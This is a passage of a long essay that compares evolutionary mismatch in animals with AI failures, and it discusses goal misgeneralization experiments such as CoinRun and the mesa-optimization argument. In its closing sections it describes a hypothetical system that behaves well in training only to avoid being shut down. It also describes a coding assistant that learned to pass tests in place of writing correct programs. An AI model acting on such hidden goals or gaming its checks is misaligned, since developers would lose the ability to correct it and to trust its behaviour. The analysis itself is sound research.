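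The reply is convincing for toasters, but applied freely it would eliminate the category of fuel failure. If the function of lungs were to exchange gases when there is air, a suffocating animal's lungs would be working perfectly. The difference is presumably whether design or selection shaped the part to stay idle when the condition is missing. Designers meant toasters to stay cold when unplugged. Fagerberg and Garson's biological example is the uterus, which gestates only after fertilization, and selection plainly favoured one that waits. Nothing comparable explains why lungs are idle in an airless room. Fuel failure is therefore close to malfunction, and whether to call it one depends partly on how much of the environment is included in the description of the function.

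For diagnosis, it is more useful to ask whether the failure continues after the trait is back in the right environment. Fagerberg describes a fish out of water. Its brain soon stops working for lack of oxygen, and eventually the lack of oxygen damages the tissue. If someone then puts the fish back in water, its brain still does not work. A mismatch can therefore exist without any malfunction, be causing one now, or have caused one in the past.

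An AI system can be in the recoverable state. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant to run each program before handing it over, and a customer installs the assistant on a machine where it has no permission to run anything. Its work gets worse, but when the customer grants the permission, it does as well as it did in training, because its parameters never changed. An engineer who had retrained it in the meantime would have been changing the model when the problem was the missing permission.

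### Signal failure

Many parts have what Neander called a *response function*, meaning that their proximal function is to produce some effect in response to an input, or in proportion to it. *Signal failure* is possible only for these parts. It occurs when the actual environment differs from the selective one with respect to the input, and as a result the part performs its proximal function in a way that no longer contributes to its more distal selected effects.

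Fagerberg's example is a gosling that hatches near a fox. Newly hatched goslings *imprint*, forming a lasting attachment to the first large, suitably moving object they see. In the environment that shaped this mechanism, that object was nearly always the mother. Goslings that followed her stayed warm, safe and fed, so selection kept the mechanism. When the first such object is a fox, the mechanism still forms an attachment, and the gosling follows an animal that may eat it.

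The mechanism's proximal function includes responding to the cue, so it can work perfectly and still produce a bad outcome. In a mismatch, the response no longer brings the benefit it used to. Even Jerome Wakefield, a critic of this account, agrees that the imprinting mechanism would have malfunctioned if it had *not* responded to a wrong animal that moved first. A gosling that hatched beside a fox and did not imprint on it would be safer than its siblings, but its imprinting mechanism would be broken. Likewise, a mayfly that ignored the strongest polarized light in view, even when that light came from a solar panel, would have something wrong with its eyes or nerves.

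Fagerberg excludes ordinary misfortune from the category. If a farmer takes away the mother that a gosling has imprinted on, the gosling loses the benefits of the attachment. But the imprinting mechanism did everything it normally does, and something else went wrong afterwards, so the mechanism has neither malfunctioned nor been mismatched. The heart with a clotted artery downstream seems to belong in the same group, because it pumps as usual on the usual signals. The failure of a distal effect therefore doesn't show that a particular trait is broken or mismatched to its environment.

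Wakefield, who defines mental disorder as harmful dysfunction, objects to this treatment of the gosling. According to Discover's *Mental Disorder in a Healthy Brain*, he thinks the fox-imprinted gosling can have a disorder even though its brain responded normally. In a 2021 reply to Garson, he went further and argued that a gosling attached to a porcupine has a dysfunction, because it would still go looking for the porcupine if someone put it beside its mother, in the environment for which selection shaped it.

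Fagerberg and Garson answer that Wakefield has to say which part is dysfunctional. It cannot be the imprinting mechanism, which would have worked perfectly if the mother had been the first thing to move. The other candidate is the stored image that now guides the gosling. But a mechanism whose job is to make such images made this one from a porcupine, so the image's function is to make the gosling follow porcupines, which it does. If the image also had the more distant function of making the gosling follow its mother, the gosling would have to follow its mother *by* following a porcupine, which is absurd. Fagerberg and Garson also suspect that the gosling's bad end influences the judgment that it is broken. People would be much less inclined to call a gosling broken if it had imprinted on a kind human who fed it and gave it a long life, even though it would have the same mechanism and the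 same sort of image.

The demand for a named part seems fair, and Wakefield does not meet it. But the difference he observed matters to anyone dealing with the result. Moving a mayfly from a solar panel to a pond solves its problem immediately, whereas returning the gosling to its mother does not. An AI model with fixed parameters may go wrong in one conversation because of a misleading message, then start the next unaffected, like the mayfly. If its developer trains it further on misleading data, it resembles the gosling, because withdrawing the data will not undo what it learned.

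Adults whose mothers went hungry in the Dutch famine have a malfunction if hunger damaged them as fetuses, but a signal failure if they responded normally to a false cue. Lloyd and colleagues write that these hypotheses make very different predictions. The most obvious difference concerns people who went hungry in the womb and stayed short of food afterwards. Damage would handicap them too, whereas a working response would give them an advantage over equally hungry people whose mothers had eaten well. The general method is to put the trait in the conditions the cue used to indicate and see whether it does well. For the assistant that learned to pass tests, this would mean giving it software with complete and current tests.

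### When one part is another part's environment

Fagerberg extends both kinds of failure to the inside of the body, where each organ relies on the others much as the whole animal relies on its surroundings. She calls the result a *somatic mismatch*. A heart that beats too slowly may deprive the brain of oxygen and make the person faint. The brain then has a fuel failure caused by a malfunction in the heart. An overactive vagus nerve, which helps regulate heart rate, can slow a healthy heart too far. Slowing in response to that nerve is one of the heart's functions, so the heart has a signal failure and the malfunction is in the nerve.

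One state can turn into the other. An overactive thyroid releases too much of the hormone thyroxine, which makes the heart beat fast and irregularly. At first the heart is only responding to a wrong signal. Over time the strain can cause heart failure, a malfunction of the heart itself that may remain after doctors correct the hormone level.

Somatic mismatch is useful for AI because developers often build a product from several components, which are easier to separate than the unlabeled parts of a trained network. Suppose a company's help desk uses one program to search its manuals and a language model to write answers from the results. A disk fault corrupts the search index, and customers start to get wrong answers. The language model wrote those answers, but if it still follows the documents it receives, it is like the heart under an overactive nerve, and the search program needs the repair.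 An engineer can check this without inspecting the model's internals, by giving it the correct pages by hand and seeing whether its answers are right.

### Cofnas's four types

Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, sorts mismatches by how a change in the environment stops a trait from producing its selected effects. In the most drastic type, the trait fails to develop. The drug thalidomide, taken during pregnancy, can severely impair the growth of a fetus's arms and hands, leaving them unable to grasp. A milder example is short sight in genetically susceptible children who learn to read early.

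The next type, ineffectiveness, covers traits that develop normally but still fail. In the early nineteenth century, nearly all peppered moths in England were white with black spots, which hid them on lichen-covered trees. Factory pollution then killed the lichens and exposed the dark bark, and the same wings made the moths conspicuous. Cofnas also counts some learning as ineffective. A pet cat may learn to shake its owner's hand whenever it is hungry because it gets a treat. The trick gets the cat fed, but the learning mechanism's function is to connect hunger with hunting, and it never does so in this home.

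In *misrepresentation*, the environment causes an organism to take one thing for another. A jackdaw reared by a human will court humans when it matures. Certain marine bacteria find water low in oxygen by following an internal magnet, which in the northern hemisphere pulls them north and therefore downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface. In the southern hemisphere, the same magnet would pull them up towards the surface. Cofnas's last type is *misresponse*, in which the organism's way of using its information no longer leads to the right result. For a wild cat, stalking leads to pouncing, pouncing to killing and killing to eating. A cat in an apartment stalks shadows, pounces on string and eats from a dish, so one step no longer leads to the next.

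The table below applies each author's definitions to the other's examples.

| Case | Type in Cofnas | Result on the definitions in Fagerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Arms after exposure to thalidomide | failure to develop | malfunction with a past environmental cause |
| Lungs without breathable air | ineffectiveness | fuel failure |
| Pale moths on dark bark | ineffectiveness | depends on how one describes the function |
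| Jackdaw that courts humans | misrepresentation | signal failure |
| Northern bacterium in southern waters | misrepresentation | signal failure |
| Indoor cat that pounces on string | misresponse | signal failure |
| Fear, in a society where danger is rare | misresponse | no mismatch |

Cofnas's definition and the proximal test disagree most clearly about arms damaged by a drug in the womb. Cofnas's definition mentions only the environment and the loss of selected effects, so the damage counts as a mismatch. On the proximal test, hands that cannot grasp have malfunctioned, and they remain so long after the drug has gone. Lloyd and colleagues side with Cofnas on a comparable case, treating children from Romanian orphanages as examples of mismatch in development. These children grew up under a regimented routine with paid carers and showed reduced brain activity and weaker attachments. Someone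 who uses "mismatch" to tell a repairer that no part is broken cannot apply it to the arms or to all of these children, though it may be right to say that a novel environment caused the damage.

Moths expose a gap in Fagerberg's scheme. Their colour is not a response to anything, so they cannot have a signal failure. If the proximal function of the wing pattern is to hide the moth against bark, the lichen was a kind of fuel, and moths on bare trees have a fuel failure. If the proximal function is just to be white with black spots, the wings still do that, and there is neither a signal failure nor a fuel failure. Yet few cases look more like mismatches. Trained systems have fixed habits of this kind too. An assistant may always write code for the version of a software library that was current during its training. When the library changes, the code stops working, but no cue has misled the assistant,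 because it was never responding to one.

Cofnas counts a society in which people are seldom afraid as evolutionarily novel, because it triggers fear less often than ancestral life did. But on Fagerberg's account, a response function requires the response only when the cue occurs, so a fear mechanism that stays inactive in safe surroundings is working properly, just as a uterus is before fertilization.

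Both schemes treat the jackdaw and the bacterium alike, but Cofnas also distinguishes misrepresentation, in which an organism misreads its situation, from misresponse, in which it reads the situation correctly but responds in a way that no longer benefits it. Fagerberg's single category does not separate the two. The line between them is not very firm. A cat that pounces on string could be mistaking it for prey, which would be misrepresentation, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it is making that mistake.

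### Must the trait once have been useful?

Under Cofnas's and Fagerberg's definitions, a mismatch must deprive a trait of something it was selected for. Other researchers commonly impose the same requirement, often without arguing for it. Wallace, Gurven and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an Evolutionary Mismatch Framework to Understand Disease Susceptibility*, write of traits that were "once advantageous". Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, describes mismatch as a loss of adaptive value when the environment changes, and contrasts it with traits that keep their value in radically different surroundings.

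Lloyd and colleagues drop the requirement, so they count the fearless island birds as mismatched whether or not fearlessness was ever an advantage. They even include traits that were harmful in the ancestral environment, if those traits later have new harmful consequences. They also include byproducts of selected traits, which were not selected themselves and which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called "spandrels".

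Neither class contains the other, because Lloyd and colleagues take the broader view of the trait but also require harm, while Cofnas does not require harm.

| | Harmful in the new environment | Harmless or beneficial there |
|---|---|---|
| Trait loses an effect for which selection kept it | both count it | only Cofnas counts it |
| Trait was neutral or a byproduct | only Lloyd and colleagues count it | neither counts it |

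Some researchers think that general intelligence evolved to handle novelty, which includes new opportunities as well as new dangers. Cofnas argues that nobody could state this hypothesis with a concept that made all novelty harmful by definition, so he includes harmless cases. Fagerberg's definitions do not mention harm either. They require a failure to produce selected effects, which usually does harm but need not. The gosling that imprinted on a kind human gets food and protection, so imprinting produces some of its distal effects, but the gosling still lacks an attachment to its mother.

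If a mismatched trait need not have been useful in the past, the class becomes very large. Humans cannot sense ionizing radiation, which made little difference to ancestors who seldom met a dangerous dose but can be fatal to someone near an unshielded source today. On this broad concept, the insensitivity is a mismatched trait, and so is almost any weakness that no earlier danger exposed. Requiring past usefulness makes the class smaller but excludes some very similar failures. Suppose the coding assistant always saves its working notes under the same file name. Every training exercise began with an empty folder, so the name never affected a score. In a customer's folder, the assistant overwrites an existing file with that name. The choice of name had no selected effect, so on the narrower view it can neither malfunction nor be mismatched. The habit of keeping notes isn't mismatched either,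 since it still helps the assistant write programs. Lloyd and colleagues, by contrast, would call the file name a mismatch.

The broad concept is more useful to a developer who wants to find failures before customers do, because a harmless accident of training can destroy a file as easily as a behaviour that training rewarded. But it can't justify the claim that makes mismatch interesting as a diagnosis, which is that the system is still doing what training selected it to do. That claim is false of the file name, which training never selected. The narrower concept can justify the claim, but it requires more evidence. Comparing folders is enough to show that the file name did no harm in training and does harm now. For a signal failure, someone has to show which effect of the behaviour led training to select it.

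## Goal misgeneralization: the argument from evolution and the experiments

Of the AI failures, goal misgeneralization most closely resembles a signal failure, because the system keeps its skills when conditions change but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Writers on AI risk predicted it before anyone had demonstrated it in a trained system, and their main evidence was human evolution.

### Sweet food and contraception

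Natural selection favored traits that helped human ancestors leave descendants, yet very few people try to leave as many descendants as they can. People like sweet food, a taste that led their ancestors to ripe fruit, and they keep eating it even when it makes them ill. They also like sex, which led their ancestors to have children, but many use contraception. By analogy, training an AI system to get a high score could produce a system that pursues something else that went along with a high score during training.

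Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used these examples in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He imagined agents who cared only about passing on their genes, and who would therefore have sex only to reproduce and give up candy once it harmed their reproductive prospects. In 2016 he turned the observation into a warning about machines in *Optimization daemons*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Natural selection, he wrote, optimized DNA so strongly that it came to specify brains that could plan for themselves. At first, pursuing these brains' goals also tended to lead to reproduction. Then people began to share knowledge, their abilities grew quickly, and in the new conditions their goals no longer reliably led to reproduction. Yudkowsky called such a planner a "daemon" of the process that made it, and thought that AI training at the time was probably too weak to create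 one. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* credits a similar idea to Wei Dai, on the mailing list SL4.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the idea in an academic paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper describes *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model itself searches for the actions that best achieve some objective. That objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on, just as people have goals other than reproduction.

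Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, they respond to the objection that plenty of people want children by pointing out that people compete far harder for prestigious jobs than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. They also imagine that doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery that prevented every illness and left the child's personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually welcome this, which suggests that they care about their children and not about their genes. They argue that an AI system that cared about friendliness in the way people care about genes would end up pursuing a "pointless shadow" of what anyone wanted.

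### Was reproduction ever the target?

Critics answer that natural selection never aimed at reproduction. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (posted online in 2013) compares four definitions of fitness and treats fitness, under each, as a measure of the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

For example, a breeder who likes pale moths might start with 50 pale and 50 dark ones. She lets 40 of the pale moths and 10 of the dark ones breed, and each leaves 10 young of its own colour. Counting those that did not breed, the pale moths average 8 offspring each and the dark moths 2. She was selecting for paleness, and these averages measure how strongly. It would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness, because whichever colour she preferred would have had the higher average. Birds that eat conspicuous moths also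 select for colour, though they have no colour preference, and the colour they spare changes with the colour of the trees.

On this view, selection favoured people who liked sweet food, wanted sex and cared for their children, and people still do all of these things. Some critics go further and conclude that if human drives have lasted this well, a system trained to care about human welfare should go on caring about it.

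The objection corrects the argument's wording more than its substance. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates the modest claim that humans regularly trade fitness against other things from the much stronger claim that an AI system which valued goodness as humans value fitness would produce a poor future. The modest claim requires only that drives which used to lead to reproduction now do so less reliably. That is an ordinary mismatch, and it doesn't depend on there being a target. In Neander's terms, the proximal effect of the liking for sweetness is to make a person eat sweet things, and reproduction is a distal effect. The liking still has its proximal effect in a sweet shop. The critics are therefore right that nothing in the person has stopped doing its job, and the defenders are right that the job no longer brings the old benefit. For AI, the disagreement is about whether training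 directly rewards what people want or something that has only accompanied it so far, which human history cannot settle.

How far people have diverged also depends on the comparison. The human population grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so an ancestral woman had on average little more than two children who lived to have children themselves. Women in many rich countries now have somewhat fewer than two, which is a modest fall. The gap looks enormous with sperm banks because the comparison is then between what people do and what they could do, the same kind of comparison that exposed the useless armour of the water fleas. Most people who use contraception are also better off for it, so there is no mismatch if the measure is their welfare. The argument works as a warning only because it puts developers in the place of natural selection. Natural selection has no interests for contraception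 to harm, but an AI system could harm the interests of developers and their customers.

Another objection is that people direct training. Developers choose a score, keep it the same for as long as they like, watch what the system does and train it again if they dislike the result. They resemble the moth breeder more than the birds, and breeders often get what they select for. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from natural selection, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they emphasize that natural selection and *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts an AI system's parameters, both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Gradient descent responds to the scores of outputs and has no access to the reasons the system produced them. A developer who rewards exactly the right outputs can still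 get the wrong goal, if that goal would have produced the same outputs throughout training. Researchers can test this reply.

Some writers also argue that because human abilities grew explosively while human genes hardly changed, an AI system might suddenly outrun the process that trains it, which they call a "sharp left turn". *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives the critics' reply that the human case had causes specific to evolution. One likely cause is that natural selection could change only genes, and left each brain to do its own learning and pass on the results. Gradient descent changes the learning system itself. This difference matters a good deal for forecasts of sudden change, but much less for whether a behaviour learned under one set of conditions will suit another.

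### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained systems in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). By their definition, it occurs when a system still acts capably after a distribution shift but earns little of the reward $R$ on which it trained, because it appears to optimize a different reward, $R'$. They call $R$ the *intended objective* and $R'$ the *behavioural objective*. If the system instead gets stuck or acts at random, its capabilities have failed to generalize.

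The word "appears" needs a test, and Langosco and colleagues take one from earlier work on "agents and devices". Suppose an observer has recorded a system's trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of its positions and moves. One explanation is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward function. Another is that it is a device, following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

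$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$

$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$

Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ are how plausible the observer finds each reward function $R$ and each rule $d$ beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the system's trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

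Langosco and colleagues checked this on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
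| Wanders until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition correctly classifies the path to the old position as an agent's and the wandering path as a device's. But Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the check covers only clear cases. They also admit that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, and that it is hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible. For their game-playing agents, they relied on observing behaviour.

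Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted a definition that would cover systems trained without rewards. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short period of extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then has three conditions in the new setting:

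- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional, but it helps with a case that Langosco and colleagues' agents-and-devices test would misclassify by Shah and colleagues' standard. An agent might run purposefully to the wrong place because it cannot recognize the right one. The test would class that as goal misgeneralization, whereas Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability unless a little tuning corrected it. The same check could be applied to the coding assistant that tries to pass tests. If brief extra training made it write correct programs for customers, it already had the ability.

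One of their small examples uses no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, as though she liked paying more and flying at night. Here are the choices it learned from, with the total under each set of weights.

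| Flight | Alice's total | Assistant's total |
|---|---|---|
| List 1: cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| List 1: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| List 1: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| List 2: cost 8, non-stop, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| List 2: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| List 2: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first in both lists, so her record gives no reason to prefer one set to the other. Suppose the next list contains two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 3 and one by night at a cost of 9. Alice's weights give them totals of −3 and −12, and the assistant's give them 3 and 11, so it books the night flight, which she would hate. The assistant makes this mistake, even though no one gave it false information, because the past lists never offered her a cheap non-stop flight by day.

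The assistant would score badly if its training reward were still applied. Langosco and colleagues point out that under reward misspecification, the unwanted behaviour still scores highly.

### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually straight past the coin.

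The reward was correct and never changed, but running right earned it in every training level. A constant reward does not determine which goal a model learns if the training levels never distinguish that goal from others. This answers critics who rely on human direction being constant, as far as a toy experiment can.

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. A share of just 2 percent greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so they were not entirely indifferent to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and 10 separately trained agents, and found almost identical scores whether or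 not the coin was visible, so any attraction was weak. In their version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

The agents' learned behavior could be described as running to the right or as running to the wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agents went through it and kept going right on all 114 occasions when they reached it. The training method also uses a *critic*, a second part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin's visibility made no measurable difference to its estimates. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. The experiment does not show what the agents were running for.

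In the maze experiments, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, so that going to the exact corner no longer always worked. The mouse still relied on the location until the region was quite large. This result is more troubling than the one from placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, because some variety in training was not enough.

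In another maze experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not learn to find it by position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which showed that it had generalized by colour rather than shape.

In the last game, an agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and only the chests earn a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it holds. Mayflies make a similar mistake when they lay their eggs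 on solar panels as if the panels were water.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became the goal because an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so keys give it more frequent feedback. They compare this to people, who pursue food and love more readily than descendants. Earlier work gives the explanation some support, since learning agents with limited experience often earn more of the true reward if they train on a substitute. A proxy can therefore be sensible to learn even if a later change makes it useless.

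### Partners, monsters and trees

DeepMind researchers had built an agent that learned from others in a simulated landscape, where it had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. A partner program often showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. Shah and colleagues, also at DeepMind, replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always moved to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It received its own score as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was capability misgeneralization, and it lowered the score much less, because an agent that does nothing useful loses almost no points.

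This is the best counterpart to the gosling and the fox. The evidence for it is also better than for most of the others, because the agent's designers were not trying to produce the failure.

Shah and colleagues designed their two grid games to show goal misgeneralization. In one, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point each time a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters nearby, so gathering shields was useful. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed every monster early but kept gathering shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had sometimes experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200 steps.

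The other game has no separate test phase. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree is about 29 percent with nine trees left, about 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear the whole grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the chance to zero for an empty grid, the trees never grew back.

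The agent had changed its own environment, as organisms do in niche construction. It is less clear whether its goal was wrong. Shah and colleagues count sustainable chopping among the goals consistent with its early behaviour, but the agent had never needed to chop sustainably and took a long time to learn how. Someone could reasonably call this incompetence under the paper's own condition about capability.

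Shah and colleagues produced their language-model example with a prompt alone. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$. In each example, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question first, such as what the value of 6 was. The prompt also described the computer's job, and that description gave it no reason to ask such questions. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user something at least once before answering, but a fixed habit of asking before answering would produce the same transcript.

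They list another language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who scored its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the diagnosis would be reward misspecification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the scores for such answers were inconsistent. Without the scores, nobody can tell which diagnosis is right.

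### What the toy cases left open

In 2023, there was no known clear case of goal misgeneralization in a product that people were using. The agent that followed the anti-expert was a research system, and InstructGPT was a doubtful case. Shah and colleagues also reinterpret some well-known failures of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. One program for skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and one for pneumonia based its predictions partly on which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both programs worked on real medical images, but Langosco and colleagues consider it difficult to separate goals from capabilities in a system that only labels pictures, and they limit their definition to agents that act. Saying that the skin cancer program had the goal of detecting rulers seems to add little.

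Designed examples cannot show how often goal misgeneralization occurs on its own, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. They suggest taking the features that never varied in training, varying each one afterwards, and counting how many of the changes lead to a wrong goal. Without such a count, we can't tell whether the failure is widespread and mostly harmless, or rare and researchers have become good at producing it.

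The experiments also left open whether any system had learned a goal in the sense that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization can each occur without the other. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, but don't claim to have found it. In all these cases, "goal" summarizes behaviour. An agent that always runs right may no more have a goal than a falling stone does, and the formal test that could in principle distinguish them takes too much computation to run on the agents of interest.

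The most alarming form of goal misgeneralization therefore remains hypothetical. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well in training because it knows that its developers would otherwise shut it down. This would meet their definition of goal misgeneralization, but it fits the idea of evolutionary mismatch badly. A mayfly responds to polarized light without anticipating solar panels, whereas this system would behave well in training because of what it expected to do later.

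In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares sharpened the argument from evolution with their case of children without DNA. That case concerns what people would accept, so If Anyone Builds It does nothing to narrow the gaps in the experiments. By 2026, language models were writing and running code for paying customers, so researchers can now look for goal misgeneralization there without building a maze to find it in.

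### Is there a correct generalization?

Some writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, object to the word "misgeneralization" because they think it suggests that training examples have one natural continuation, which the system has missed. A person who uses a condom has not extended the concept of genetic fitness wrongly, because natural selection never gave people that concept. The objectors also think the word hides a difference that matters for repair. One system might have a single concept, for example of happiness, that goes wrong in unusual cases, so that it would drug people to make them happy. Another might have several aims that happened to balance in training but not afterwards, and its developers would have to give it one aim before they could correct it. One proposed replacement is "malgeneralization", though some people think it sounds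 like malice.

Defenders reply that programmers routinely say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what they planned. They add that the "goal" in "goal misgeneralization" is the one that best describes the system's behaviour, so the system doesn't need to have a concept that it extends to new cases. If the system that drugs people was rewarded for making them happy, and they now report perfect happiness, it is still scoring well, which would make it a case of misspecification.

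The reply succeeds where the designers' plan is clear. In CoinRun they wanted the agent to reach the coin, and the reward for reaching it means the same thing wherever the coin is. The plan is less clear in the maze with the yellow gem, because the agent was trained on a yellow diagonal line, and the designers could have cared about either its colour or its shape. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the agent's choice of the gem a misgeneralization only if the designers meant it to collect lines. If the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same 89 percent would have been a success.

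The coding assistant falls between these cases, because passing tests and writing correct programs always coincided in its exercises. So whether it has misgeneralized depends on how we extend its training reward to customers' software, just as the diagnosis of mismatch depended on the choice of $f$.

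## Deciding what a trained behaviour was for

A diagnosis of mismatch depends on what the behaviour did in the past that led training to keep it. That is hard to establish for the coding assistant, whose history involves tests, customers and the developer's wishes. The CoinRun agent has a simpler history, because a line of code sets its reward. Everyone agrees that it runs to the right-hand end of the level, usually past a coin that the researchers have moved, but its behaviour allows three different verdicts.

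### Three verdicts on the CoinRun agent

If the behaviour was for reaching the right-hand end, the agent works, because it reaches the end of the test levels as skilfully as it did in training.

Suppose instead that the behaviour was for getting the coin, and that the agent got it by running right. Running right is then the proximal function and getting the coin is a distal effect. The agent still runs right, but this no longer leads to the coin, so the agent is mismatched, like the mayfly on the solar panel.

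If instead getting the coin is itself the proximal function, the agent's job is to touch a coin whenever the level contains one. The test levels contain a coin and the agent runs past it, so it is malfunctioning, like a plugged-in toaster whose coils stay cold when someone presses the lever.

The malfunction verdict looks weakest, because the agent gets the coin by running and jumping to where it lies, so touching the coin is not its nearest effect. The agent's parameters are also the same in both kinds of level, and if the researchers put the coin back at the end, the agent gets it again. A defender could reply that the agent was defective all along, as a smoke alarm without a battery is defective even before a fire. But a smoke alarm needs a battery because its makers designed it to have one. If training never gave the agent the ability to steer by the coin, nothing in it is broken or missing.

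Choosing between the other two verdicts is harder, because in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end. A simple version of the training rule shows why the records cannot settle the matter. After the agent has played a level, training changes its parameters $\theta$ by

$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of screens and moves, $R(\tau)$ is the reward it earned, $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of that sequence under the current parameters, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Moves that led to a reward become more probable. The method that Langosco and colleagues used is more elaborate, but in it too the reward matters only as a number received.

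The designers could instead have used a reward $R'$ for reaching the spot beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. In every training level $R'(\tau) = R(\tau)$, so every change to the parameters would have been the same. With the same starting point and random choices, training would have produced the same network. Under $R'$, its behaviour in the test levels would be a success. We therefore cannot tell from the finished network or its training log which reward the designers used.

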